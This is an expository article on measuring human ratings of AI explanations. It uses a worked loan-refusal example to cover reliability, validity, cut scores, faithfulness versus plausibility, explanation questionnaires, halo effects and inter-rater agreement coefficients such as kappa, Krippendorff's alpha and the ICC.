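# Human ratings of AI explanations: how reliable they are and whether they can support fixed cut-offs

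## From a rater's score to a pass or a fail

Developers, buyers and auditors collect human ratings of the reasons an AI system gives for its outputs. They use these ratings to judge explainability, meaning how far a stated audience can obtain and understand those reasons. The same reviewers may also score traceability. Source traceability is whether a reader can follow a claim in an output to a source that supports it, and process traceability is whether records let an investigator reconstruct the data, model version and steps behind the output. Someone then averages the scores, and some organisations compare the average with a fixed cut-off to decide whether the system passes.

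Examiners had to turn essay scores into passes and fails long before people began rating AI explanations, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. Since 1966, the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) have jointly published *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which gives guidance on what test scores can support.

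In an invented example, a lender wants an AI assistant to explain loan refusals to applicants turned down by its scoring model. Before release, the lender draws 50 explanations from a trial, and three reviewers score each one from 1 to 5. The 150 scores total 615, an average of 4.1. The lender's rule is to release the assistant if the average is 4.0 or above, so the assistant goes live.

The explanations could take several forms. A feature attribution lists the facts that went into the model, each with a number for how strongly it pushed the decision, such as 0.42 towards refusal for existing debt and 0.10 towards approval for length of employment. A counterfactual states a change that would have reversed the outcome, such as £3,000 less debt. A written rationale is a paragraph of reasons, which a language model may write after the decision. Chain-of-thought text is the reasoning a language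 model writes out before its answer, so it would be available here only if a language model had made the decision. An answer with citations gives a source for each claim, such as a line in the credit file or a clause in the lender's policy. The form affects what a reviewer can check. A reviewer can look up the debt in the credit file, but cannot tell from reading a written rationale whether the debt affected the model's decision.

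The reviewers work from a rubric, a written scoring guide that names the criteria and describes what each score on each criterion looks like. NCME's *Assessment Glossary* lists rules, principles and illustrations among a rubric's parts. An anchor is a description or sample that fixes the meaning of one score. In the loan rubric, the anchor for a 4 might be "gives the main reason in words the applicant will understand, but omits a lesser one". Essay examiners use whole scripts as anchors. HMH's *Glossary of Testing, Measurement*, from an American educational publisher, describes "anchor papers" as student responses that exemplify each possible score and guide raters during training.

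An item is whatever receives a score. In the loan case, an item is one explanation, and in a review of source traceability it would be one claim with its source. (In school testing, an item is usually the question the candidate answers.) The cut-off, called a "cut score" in testing, is the fixed score at or above which a system or an explanation passes. The lender's cut-off is 4.0.

### Reliability and validity

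In classical test theory, the oldest mathematical account of test scores, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances add, and reliability is the share that belongs to the true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

A value of 1 means all the variation in the scores comes from real differences between items, and 0 means all of it comes from raters or chance.

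Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define a "true score" as the average of the observed scores over repetitions of the measurement. They set aside the "platonic" reading, in which the true score is the correct answer. The true score of a loan explanation is therefore the average it would get from an endless supply of similar reviewers, which may be far from the score it deserves.

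Somebody also has to decide what counts as a repetition. It could mean using other reviewers, the same reviewers on another day, or a new batch of refusals, and each choice includes different sources of error. Lee and Harris say that no choice is right for every purpose, but that the estimate should match the choice. They give the example of an investigator who cares about consistency across occasions but computes a coefficient from one sitting. That coefficient leaves out the variation between occasions and will probably be too high. A reliability figure from three colleagues on one afternoon has the same weakness if the lender wants to know what reviewers in general would find.

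NCME defines validity as the degree to which accumulated evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of scores for a given use. So a rubric can be valid only for a particular interpretation and use of its scores. For example, the loan scores might be good evidence that applicants find the letters clear but poor evidence that the letters are true.

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. Suppose a model refuses an application because of the applicant's postcode, but the explanation gives high existing debt as the reason, when the debt made no difference. The explanation is two courteous, well-organised sentences, and all three reviewers give it a 5. They agree perfectly, but their scores don't measure whether the applicant learned the real reason.

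Systematic error does not show up as unreliability. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, separates systematic from random measurement error, and only random error makes scores unstable. If every reviewer favours long explanations, long explanations will consistently score higher, and this shared bias can make the ratings look more reliable. Lee and Harris point out that bias can lower validity without affecting reliability, and that when variation in bias does enter a reliability coefficient, it counts as part of the true scores and raises the coefficient.

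The opposite failure is a sensible question that gets unreliable answers. The lender might ask reviewers whether an applicant could act on the explanation. But one reviewer thinks of a salaried applicant with savings, another of someone with neither, and the same letter gets a 2, a 5 and a 3. Suppose the explanations' true scores have a variance of 0.25 and a single reviewer's error has a variance of 1. The reliability of one score is then 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2. Four fifths of the variation is noise, so a lender who sent the lowest-scoring letters back for rewriting would largely be choosing letters that scored low by chance.

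### Six premises

Between the reviewers' numbers and the decision to release lies an argument, which the lender may never have written down. It has six premises:

1. The rubric names a definite property.
2. Qualified raters give similar scores.
3. It makes sense to average the scores.
4. The average tracks the property.
5. The cut-off lies where acceptable and unacceptable part.
6. The average is precise enough near the cut-off.

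A reviewer asked to "rate the quality of the explanation" may score politeness, brevity, completeness or truth. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels in measuring such a concept. In the loan case, the background concept is explainability, with all its loose meanings. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, for instance that the applicant, after reading, can name the fact that decided the refusal. The instrument is the rubric the three reviewers use, and the measurements are the 150 numbers. Wallach and colleagues observe that people who evaluate AI systems appear to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. Without an explicit definition, nobody can say what would make a score wrong. The definition must also specify the audience. A table of feature attributions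 might deserve a 5 as an explanation for a credit analyst but a 2 for the applicant, and if reviewers had different readers in mind, their average score would not measure how good the explanation is for either.

The three reviewers stand in for a larger pool, and their scores are useful to the extent that other qualified reviewers would have given similar ones. Agreement coefficients measure this similarity, usually after an allowance for matches expected by chance. "Qualified" must be defined by something other than agreement. If the lender keeps only reviewers who score like their colleagues, high agreement is guaranteed and is evidence of very little.

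Averaging treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although the anchors may establish only that each score is better than the one below. It also lets good explanations offset bad ones. An average of 4.1 across 50 letters can come from 45 letters at 4 and five at 5, or from 40 that average 4.75 and ten that average 1.5. In the second case, one refused applicant in five gets a letter that is close to useless. The same can happen within a single letter. In what NCME calls analytic scoring, reviewers score each criterion separately and then combine the results, so a high score for clarity can offset a low one for accuracy.

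An average score may not track the property it is meant to measure, even if the property is well defined and the averaging is sensible. Reviewers read the explanation but seldom see how the model works, so their scores may reflect plausibility (how convincing the explanation seems) when the lender wanted faithfulness (how accurately it reports what caused the output). *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* uses a list of types of evidence for validity from earlier work by Jacobs and Wallach. Face validity means that the measurements look plausible. Convergent validity means that they correlate with other measurements of the same thing, which is much harder to establish. For the loan letters, a tester could lower the debt in an applicant's file and run the model again. If the application is still refused, an explanation that gave debt as the decisive reason is doubtful whatever its score, unless some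 other fact was enough for a refusal by itself.

*Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a training text on cut scores, reports the measurement theorist Michael Kane's distinction between a passing score, which is a point on the scale, and a performance standard, which is the minimally adequate level of performance. The lender's passing score is 4.0, and its performance standard might be that applicants learn the main reason for their refusal. The lender could be right about what applicants are owed and still have picked a number that does not correspond to it. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, from the American testing organisation ETS, defines cut scores as "selected points" on a scale, which means someone has to choose them. If the lender chose 4.0 because it is a round number, or because the anchor for a 4 sounded good enough, nothing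 ties that score to adequate performance. The anchor also describes one letter, while the rule applies to the average of fifty.

Specialists disagree about how literally to take the idea of a point that separates acceptable from unacceptable. Gregory Cizek's definition in *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* concentrates on the procedure for setting a cut-off, which people should be able to derive rationally, apply consistently and describe explicitly, because the decision is a matter of judgment throughout. The definition does not refer to a "true" dividing point between two real states. A lender that accepts this view has less to defend, but it must still have reached its cut-off of 4.0 by a procedure it can state and justify.

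Finally, the average has to be precise enough to show which side of the cut-off it falls on. In the loan case, it is a tenth of a point above. Suppose the three reviewers' own averages were 4.4, 4.1 and 3.8. Without the most generous reviewer, the overall average would have been 3.95, and the assistant would have stayed in testing. With the same spread around an average of 4.7, leaving out any reviewer would not have changed the result, because even the harshest reviewer's average would have been 4.4. Error can also vary in size along a scale, as Lee and Harris note of test scores, so the average needs to be precise near the cut-off. Collecting more letters evens out slips on single letters, but a reviewer who is strict by temperament is strict on all of them, and only more reviewers will reduce that effect.

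With enough raters, the average score can be steady even if individual scores differ a good deal. But if the average is close to the cut-off, it can be unclear whether the explanation passes, even when the raters nearly agree.

A fixed cut-off needs all six premises, and strong evidence for one does not support the others. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, can be only about 53 per cent sure that all six are true. If a premise fails, the 4.1 rating no longer gives the lender a reason to think that the assistant explains well enough, though this does not show that it explains badly.

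### Ranking systems and passing them

Many uses of ratings, such as comparing two assistants, are less demanding than deciding a pass or a fail. Suppose the lender has a second assistant on trial, and the same three reviewers give its explanations of the same 50 refusals an average score of 3.6. The lender wants to know which assistant explains better. The position of the cut-off doesn't affect the answer, and neither does much of the disagreement between reviewers. If stricter reviewers had scored every letter half a point lower, the averages would have been 3.6 and 3.1. The first assistant would still have scored higher than the second, but it would no longer have passed.

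If one reviewer scores three letters 5, 4 and 3 and another scores them 4, 3 and 2, they rank the letters in the same order but never agree on a score. NCME distinguishes inter-rater agreement, the consistency of the ratings themselves, from inter-rater reliability in the narrower sense of consistent rank order. Consistent rank order can be enough to compare systems, but applying a cut-off also requires the scores to be at the right level.

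Comparing the assistants also relies less on averaging. The lender could drop the scale, show reviewers the two letters for each refusal side by side, and count how often they prefer one assistant's letter. This count doesn't require equal steps between scores. Precision still matters, but for measuring the gap between the assistants, half a point in this case, rather than the distance from 4.0.

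Ranking still depends on the other premises. The reviewers must be judging a definite property, and their preferences must track it. Otherwise, the lender learns only which assistant writes letters the reviewers find more agreeable. The reviewers must also be equally strict with both assistants. If different panels score the two assistants, a half-point difference may be due to the panels. Nor does a ranking show whether either assistant is adequate, since the better one may still leave most applicants with no idea why the lender refused them.

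## What a rating of an explanation measures

Plausibility, faithfulness, explainability and the two kinds of traceability are different properties, and one can be present without another. This casts doubt on the lender's first premise, that its rubric refers to a definite property. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems, so it depends on both the text and the reader. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reports the causes of the output, and readers' opinions don't affect it. Explainability concerns the system's actual reasons, so a system that sends applicants clear but false reasons has not explained itself to them.

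The letter that attributes the refusal to debt, when the postcode caused it, is plausible but unfaithful. Suppose instead that the scoring model uses 300 facts about each applicant, and the applicant receives a correct table of how much each one contributed to the score. The table is faithful, but most applicants could not find the main reason in it, so the system is not explainable to them.

Suppose a letter says that the lender never lends more than 40 per cent of an applicant's income, and cites clause 7.2 of the lending policy, which actually deals with joint applications. A reviewer who checks only that the clause exists will pass the claim, although it fails on source traceability. Even if the clause did contain the 40 per cent rule, the explanation might still be unfaithful, because the scoring model may have refused the application for another reason.

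Records can be complete and still explain nothing. The lender might store the application, the exact model version and every calculation, so that an engineer can rerun the decision and get the same refusal. That is full process traceability, even if the log is 40,000 lines of numbers from which nobody can extract a reason. (If the log is in codes and the lender has lost the key, so that nobody can rerun anything, process traceability has gone as well.)

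A reviewer who can give only one score could honestly rate any of these cases 2 or 5, depending on which property they had in mind.

### Why convincing explanations are not evidence of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue against using human judgements of an explanation's quality to measure its faithfulness. Readers cannot compare the explanation with how the model reached its output, because if they knew that, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that these judgements measure plausibility.

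They give the example of a system in which one component makes the decision and another, trained on explanations written by people, writes the explanation. The second component learns what a human explanation sounds like, but its training doesn't guarantee that its text matches the first component's reasons. They suggest the worst case may be a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the explanation convincing and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

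Comparing the explanation with reasons that experts wrote down beforehand does not solve the problem, because experts write what the model ought to have relied on. When the model gets a case wrong for a bad reason, a faithful explanation includes that reason and so scores poorly against the experts' version.

Measuring how well people perform with explanations also doesn't show whether the explanations reveal what drove the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights the words that supposedly mattered most to the model. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the content-word maps more convincing and rely on the model more when they see one, so they make better decisions even though none of the maps show what drove the model.

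The argument has a gap. An engineer could test the model, discover that the postcode caused a refusal, and then mark the applicant's letter for accuracy. The engineer already understands the decision, but the applicant still needs the letter. However, the evidence comes from the test, and the engineer only compares the letter with it. The argument still holds for reviewers who have only the text, as most people who fill in rating forms do.

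One test of faithfulness is erasure, in which the tester deletes the words or facts that the explanation names as most important and checks whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation method to fail a strict test somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and to work out when a method is faithful enough for a given use. A rubric that offered only "faithful" and "unfaithful" would set a standard that probably no system meets.

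Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well readers identify causes in chain-of-thought text, which looks like a record of them. They took the text that two reasoning models wrote while solving 15 simple maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence differed in meaning, the deleted one counted as a cause. Eighty people with university degrees then saw a later sentence and four earlier ones, and had to pick the one whose removal had changed it. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was correct only about 40 per cent of the time.

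This test was hard and narrow. In one problem about a runner, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Removing it changed how the model began its next sentence, but might not have changed its answer. So the result is strong evidence that readers cannot see what drives each sentence of such a text, and weaker evidence about whether they can see what drives the final decision.

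### What a reviewer can judge from the text

A reviewer can judge from a letter alone whether it is clear, consistent and on topic. Many other criteria look similar on a form but require information from outside the letter. *Explanation as Evaluation*, a 2026 workshop paper by Groth, Cochez and colleagues, lists some twenty criteria from research on the quality of arguments. A reviewer can judge coherence, conciseness and clarity from the text, but soundness, timeliness and the use of evidence depend on facts outside it. For example, a reviewer cannot tell whether evidence is representative without knowing what the writer left out. Persuasiveness and accessibility depend on the intended audience, so a reviewer outside that audience has to guess at them.

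None of their criteria is specifically about whether the explanation reports the model's own reasons. This matters for their larger proposal to use the quality of a system's explanations as a measure of how well the system performs. A system could reach a wrong prediction through bad reasoning and give a well-constructed argument for it, and only a rater who checked the premises would mark it down.

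For the loan letters, a reviewer needs the credit file to check the stated debt and the policy to check that a clause supports a claim. Finding out whether applicants understand the letter requires asking them. Checking that the debt caused the refusal requires access to the model, and checking process traceability requires the records and an attempt to rerun the decision.

A reader who has several letters and the applicants' files can occasionally catch an unfaithful explanation without examining the model. If a letter gives earning less than £25,000 as the only reason for a refusal, and the files show that the lender approved someone earning £22,000, the explanation is at least incomplete. But even if the reader finds no such conflicts, every letter may still give the wrong reasons.

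### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Researchers often use a ready-made questionnaire instead of writing their own rubric. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues published one, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). Users rate eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The paper defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system.

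| Item | Users rate whether the explanation… | What the answer reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | leaves them understanding how the tool works | Felt understanding |
| 2 | is satisfying | Satisfaction |
| 3 | has enough detail | Perceived level of detail |
| 4 | seems complete | Perceived completeness |
| 5 | tells them how to use the tool | Perceived practical guidance |
| 6 | is useful for their goals | Perceived usefulness |
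| 7 | shows them how accurate the tool is | Felt knowledge of the tool's accuracy |
| 8 | lets them judge when to trust the tool | Confidence in their own reliance on it |

Item 7 is the easiest to misread because it is about the accuracy of the tool, such as how often the scoring model is right about who will repay, not the accuracy of the explanation. Item 4 is about whether the explanation *seems* complete, so a user who doesn't know what is missing can strongly agree with it. No item measures faithfulness or either kind of traceability.

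This gap follows from how the field divided up the work of evaluating explanations. In slides, Hoffman (2019) put "veridicality or fidelity" first among the research literature's criteria for good explanations, but left it out of a separate list of the judgements that users make. The companion checklist for independent researchers in Hoffman and colleagues' *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) also has no question about whether the explanation is true to the model, though it would be the obvious place for one. The checklist covers much the same ground as the satisfaction scale, from detail and completeness to trustworthiness.

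That paper also drops the item about trust from the satisfaction scale, leaving seven items, and warns that people may report satisfaction when their understanding is "piecemeal or flawed". The eight-item version is still used, for instance in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026).

Little evidence supports the scale. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers how essential each draft question was, and dropped a question about irrelevant details that many of them found confusing. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large but only marginally significant difference. The eight published items cannot total more than 40, so the volunteers presumably used a longer version. The researchers had made the bad explanations sparse,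 with irrelevant details and some errors. The scale may well detect such faults, but the comparison included no well-written explanation that was wrong about the cause.

### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, adapted a ten-item software usability questionnaire to create the System Causability Scale. They use "explainability" in a technical sense, for highlighting the parts of a model that contributed to a prediction, and "causability" for how far an explanation gives a user causal understanding. The scale measures causability, so even by their own definitions a high score is not evidence of explainability.

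| Item | Users rate whether… | What the answer reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the data covered all the relevant known causes precisely enough | The user's view of the inputs, given their expertise |
| 2 | they understood the explanations in the context of their work | Felt understanding |
| 3 | they could change the level of detail | A feature of the interface |
| 4 | they understood without support | Ease of understanding |
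| 5 | the explanations helped them understand causality | Felt causal understanding |
| 6 | they could use the explanations with what they already knew | Fit with prior knowledge |
| 7 | they found no inconsistencies between explanations | Consistency, as far as they noticed |
| 8 | most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations | A guess about other people |
| 9 | they needed no further references, such as guidelines | Felt sufficiency of sources |
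| 10 | the explanations came promptly and efficiently | Speed and delivery |

Item 1 comes closest to measuring a fact independent of the rater. A cardiologist can say whether a risk calculator takes in blood pressure and smoking. But a model can receive the right inputs and ignore most of them, so the cardiologist's answer does not show what caused a prediction. Item 6 may favour unfaithful explanations, since one that repeats what a doctor already believes is easier to use than an accurate report of a strange reason. Item 9 comes closest on either scale to measuring source traceability, but users can agree with it without opening any of the references.

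Each item receives 1 to 5 points, and the score is the total divided by 50. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.2, and a user who is neutral on every item gives 0.6, which a reader could easily mistake for mild approval. Holzinger and colleagues illustrated the scale with one doctor's ratings of a heart-disease risk calculator, which totalled 43 points, or 0.86. This single example gives little evidence of how the scale behaves with other people or other systems.

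Later researchers have questioned the scale's mixture of items. *Measures for explainable AI* describes the scale as combining the intrinsic goodness of explanations with the user's satisfaction. The Italian version in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) leaves out item 8 because it scored too low when experts rated the content of each item.

### The halo effect

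Separate criteria only help if reviewers judge them separately. Under the halo effect, one overall impression drives the scores on every criterion, so a reviewer who likes a letter's tone also marks it up for completeness and accuracy. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an old textbook, gives figures from the psychologist Edward Thorndike for a single judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.64 with those for character and 0.51 with those for physique. The correlation with physique suggests a halo effect, because there is little reason to expect clever cadets to have much better physiques.

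High correlations among a rater's sub-scores do not prove a halo, since good work is often good in several respects. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a study of language models that grade essays, Sunkavalli (2026) defines halo as only the correlation beyond what real differences in ability explain. This remainder is hard to estimate. For the same trained human raters, it was between 0.00 and 0.26 in one statistical analysis and between 0.36 and 0.59 in another.

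Ratings of AI explanations show the same ambiguity. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated 30 scenarios on eight measures, and most of the average ratings rose and fell together, including those for completeness, trust and fairness. Complexity was an exception, but it also had a different kind of scale, with the ideal in the middle. The higher-rated explanations may really have been more complete and fairer, or people may have liked some explanations more and therefore rated them higher on most measures.

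Scoring one criterion at a time may reduce the problem. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models score each criterion in a separate request, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The experiment did not cover human reviewers, but the lender could have its reviewers score all 50 letters for clarity before scoring any for accuracy. It could also add a few letters that are courteous and well organised but wrong about the facts in the file. If reviewers give these letters accuracy scores as high as the others', the scores are not measuring accuracy.

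### Cronbach's alpha

Questionnaire designers usually report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the different questions on a form. For k questions,

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the individual questions / variance of the total score)

Alpha is 0 when the answers to the questions are unrelated, because the variance of the total score then equals the sum of the variances of the separate questions. It approaches 1 when the answers rise and fall together, which makes the variance of the total much larger than that sum.

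Alpha can be high even when raters disagree, though readers sometimes take a high value to mean that they agreed. Suppose two reviewers score four letters for clarity, completeness and accuracy, and each gives a letter the same score on all three. The first reviewer gives the letters 5, 4, 2 and 1, while the second gives them 1, 2, 4 and 5. Across the eight completed forms, each question has a variance of 2.5, so the three variances sum to 7.5, and the total score has a variance of 22.5. Alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 7.5/22.5) = 1, the highest possible value, even though the reviewers ranked the letters in opposite orders.

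In Lee and Harris's terms, alpha treats the questions as repetitions of the measurement. A lender that wants to know about other reviewers needs to treat the reviewers as the repetitions instead. Consistency across questions and agreement between reviewers can differ in real data. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.88 across five questions that behaved as one factor, but low agreement between individual raters.

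A halo effect also raises alpha, because it makes the answers to different questions more alike. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 for the satisfaction scale and call its internal consistency excellent. That figure could arise because all eight questions measure a user's sense of understanding, but it could equally arise because a general liking for the explanation affects every answer.

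### When satisfaction is the aim

The lender might fairly reply that it wants applicants to be satisfied with their letters, and that applicants are best placed to report this. If the aim is fewer confused phone calls and complaints, perceived quality is a sensible target, and its difference from faithfulness is not a relevant objection.

But the lender then has to ask the applicants who received the explanations. Hoffman and colleagues intend their scale for users who have worked with the system and received its explanations, and *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) likewise holds that satisfaction must be assessed while a user is trying to understand a system or achieve a task. Three reviewers in the lender's office have not been refused a loan and do not need one, so their scores are predictions of what applicants will feel. The lender would have to check those predictions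 against applicants' own ratings.

Satisfaction scores are useful for improving a design. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) places them in the design cycle, where they can guide changes before release. The lender could use them to choose between two wordings of the same reasons, or to find the letters that leave applicants annoyed or confused. If an engineer has already checked the reasons against the model, choosing the clearer wording doesn't make the letters less faithful to it.

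The scores cannot show that applicants have learned anything. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim US Social Security payments. A third received explanations with useful information, a third received explanations with nothing new, and the rest received none. In a later test without help, people who had seen the useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had seen the empty ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied with their explanations. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes the same pattern with chess puzzles. Both studies are about how well people learned a task, so they are not direct evidence about faithfulness, but they show that users can misjudge even whether an explanation helped them.

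A satisfaction score should also be labelled as one. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) prints the seven satisfaction items word for word as an "Explainability Scale" and credits them to a different framework. A manager who sees a high average under that heading could reasonably conclude that users had received the system's real reasons and understood them, when users had reported only that they felt they had.

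## How agreement between raters is calculated

The lender's second premise is that other qualified reviewers would have given the letters scores similar to those from its own three reviewers. Several coefficients measure agreement between reviewers, and they can give very different values for the same scores. Here are the scores that two of the reviewers, A and B, gave to ten letters.

| Letter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
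|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Reviewer B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The reviewers gave the same score to six letters and were one point apart on the other four.

| Coefficient | What it measures | Scores it suits | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often two raters give the same score | Any categories | 60% |
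| Cohen's kappa | Exact matches beyond those expected by chance | Unordered categories, two raters | 0.48 |
| Weighted kappa | Closeness beyond chance, with small gaps counted as small errors | Ordered scores, two raters | 0.87 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | Disagreement relative to chance, for interchangeable raters | Ordered scores, any number of raters, gaps allowed | 0.84 |
| ICC(2,1) | Reliability of one rater's score | Numerical scores, same raters for every item | 0.88 |
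| ICC(2,k) | Reliability of the mean of k raters | Numerical scores, same raters for every item | 0.94 |

One report could give an agreement of 0.48 and another 0.94 for these ten letters, and neither would contain an error.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the number of matching scores divided by the number of items, here 6/10. Freelon, in a paper on software for these calculations, classes it as a nominal-level coefficient, meaning it treats scores as unordered labels. A 4 against a 5 therefore counts as full disagreement, just like a 1 against a 5. Percent agreement also includes matches that two careless reviewers would reach by luck.

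The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to allow for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often A and B would match if each kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. A gave a 4 to 40% of the letters and B to 30%, so both would give a 4 to 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 of the letters. Adding the same product for each of the other scores gives 0.23. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.23) / (1 − 0.23), or 0.48. A kappa of 0 means the reviewers matched as often as chance predicts, and a negative kappa means they matched less often.

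Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the distance between the two scores, most often the square of the difference:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

Four letters have a penalty of 1 and six have a penalty of 0, so the observed average is 0.4. The chance average is the average squared difference across all 100 pairings of A's ten scores with B's ten, which is 3.1. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.4/3.1, or 0.87. The analyst chooses the penalty, and using the plain difference instead of its square gives 0.71 for the same scores.

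### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha has the same general form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha and weighted kappa estimate chance agreement differently. Kappa uses each reviewer's own mix of scores, whereas alpha pools all the scores regardless of who gave them. Alpha therefore suits a lender whose reviewers are supposed to be interchangeable.

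The analyst must also choose how to measure the distance between two scores. A nominal distance counts any mismatch as 1, and an interval distance is the difference between the two scores. An ordinal distance assumes only that the scores have an order. To calculate it, the analyst lines up all 20 scores from lowest to highest and gives each score the average of the places it occupies. The two 1s are in places 1 and 2, so their position is 1.5. The 2s are at position 4, the 3s at 7.5, the 4s at 13 and the 5s at 18.5. The ordinal distance is the gap between two scores' positions, so a 4 and a 5 are 5.5 apart but a 2 and a 3 are only 3.5 apart, because these reviewers gave more 4s and 5s than 2s and 3s.

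Alpha uses squared distances. Three of the mismatched letters have a distance of 5.5 and one has a distance of 3.5, so the squared distances total 3 × 30.25 + 12.25 = 103, an average of 10.3 over ten letters. The average squared distance across all 190 possible pairs of the 20 scores is 65.7. Alpha is 1 − 10.3/65.7, or 0.84. It would be 0.50 with a nominal distance and 0.88 with an interval distance.

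Alpha can be calculated even when some scores are missing. If m reviewers score a letter, each pair of their scores is weighted by 1/(m − 1), which keeps letters with many scores from having too much influence. A letter with only one score is excluded. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example with four observers and twelve items, in which seven of the 48 scores are missing. Another score is excluded because it is the only one for its item, leaving 40. Alpha for these data is 0.743 with a nominal distance, 0.815 with an ordinal one and 0.849 with an interval one, so an alpha reported without its distance is hard to interpret.

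### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, treats scores as numbers and divides their variance into parts. Each score is the sum of an overall average, something about the letter, something about the reviewer's strictness, and a remainder. Call the variances of the last three V(letters), V(reviewers) and V(remainder). Then

ICC(2,1) = V(letters) / (V(letters) + V(reviewers) + V(remainder))

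ICC(2,k) = V(letters) / (V(letters) + (V(reviewers) + V(remainder)) / k)

This is the reliability formula of classical test theory, with differences in how strict reviewers are counted as error. The 2 means that the reviewers are drawn from a larger pool and each one scores every letter. The second symbol shows whether the result is for one reviewer or for the mean of k reviewers.

The three variances come from mean squares. The overall average of the 20 scores is 3.4.

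- For letters, take each letter's average, square its distance from 3.4, add these up and multiply by the two reviewers. That gives 28.8, and dividing by 9 (one less than the number of letters) gives 3.2.
- For reviewers, the averages are 3.5 and 3.3. The squared distances from 3.4 add up to 0.02, and multiplying by ten letters gives 0.2. Dividing by 1 leaves it at 0.2.
- For the remainder, the squared distances of all 20 scores from 3.4 total 30.8. Subtracting 28.8 and 0.2 leaves 1.8, and dividing by 9 gives 0.2.

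V(remainder) is 0.2, and V(letters) is (3.2 − 0.2)/2 = 1.5. V(reviewers) is (0.2 − 0.2)/10 = 0, because the reviewers' averages differ by no more than the remainder alone would produce. ICC(2,1) is 1.5/1.7, or 0.88, and the ICC for the mean of the two reviewers is 1.5/1.6, or 0.94.

The lender should quote 0.94 only if it will keep averaging two reviewers' ratings. If it tests the process with two reviewers but then assigns only one to each letter to save money, it should quote 0.88.

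An ICC also depends on how much the letters differ in quality. Suppose the lender improves its assistant until all the letters are fairly good and V(letters) falls from 1.5 to 0.1. The reviewers are as consistent as before, with a remainder of 0.2, but ICC(2,1) drops to 0.1/0.3, or 0.33.

### How much averaging helps

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a mean from the reliability of a single rater. Let T be the variance of the true scores and E the variance of one rater's error, so that one rater's reliability is r = T/(T + E). If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, averaging k raters leaves T alone and cuts the error variance to E/k. The reliability of the mean is

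T / (T + E/k) = kT / (kT + E)

Dividing top and bottom by T + E turns T into r and E into 1 − r, which gives

reliability of the mean of k raters = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the ten letters, r = 0.88 and k = 2 give 0.94, as before. The formula is more useful when single raters are unreliable. If one reviewer has a reliability of 0.2, three reviewers together have a reliability of 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. The lender would need 16 reviewers to reach 0.80.

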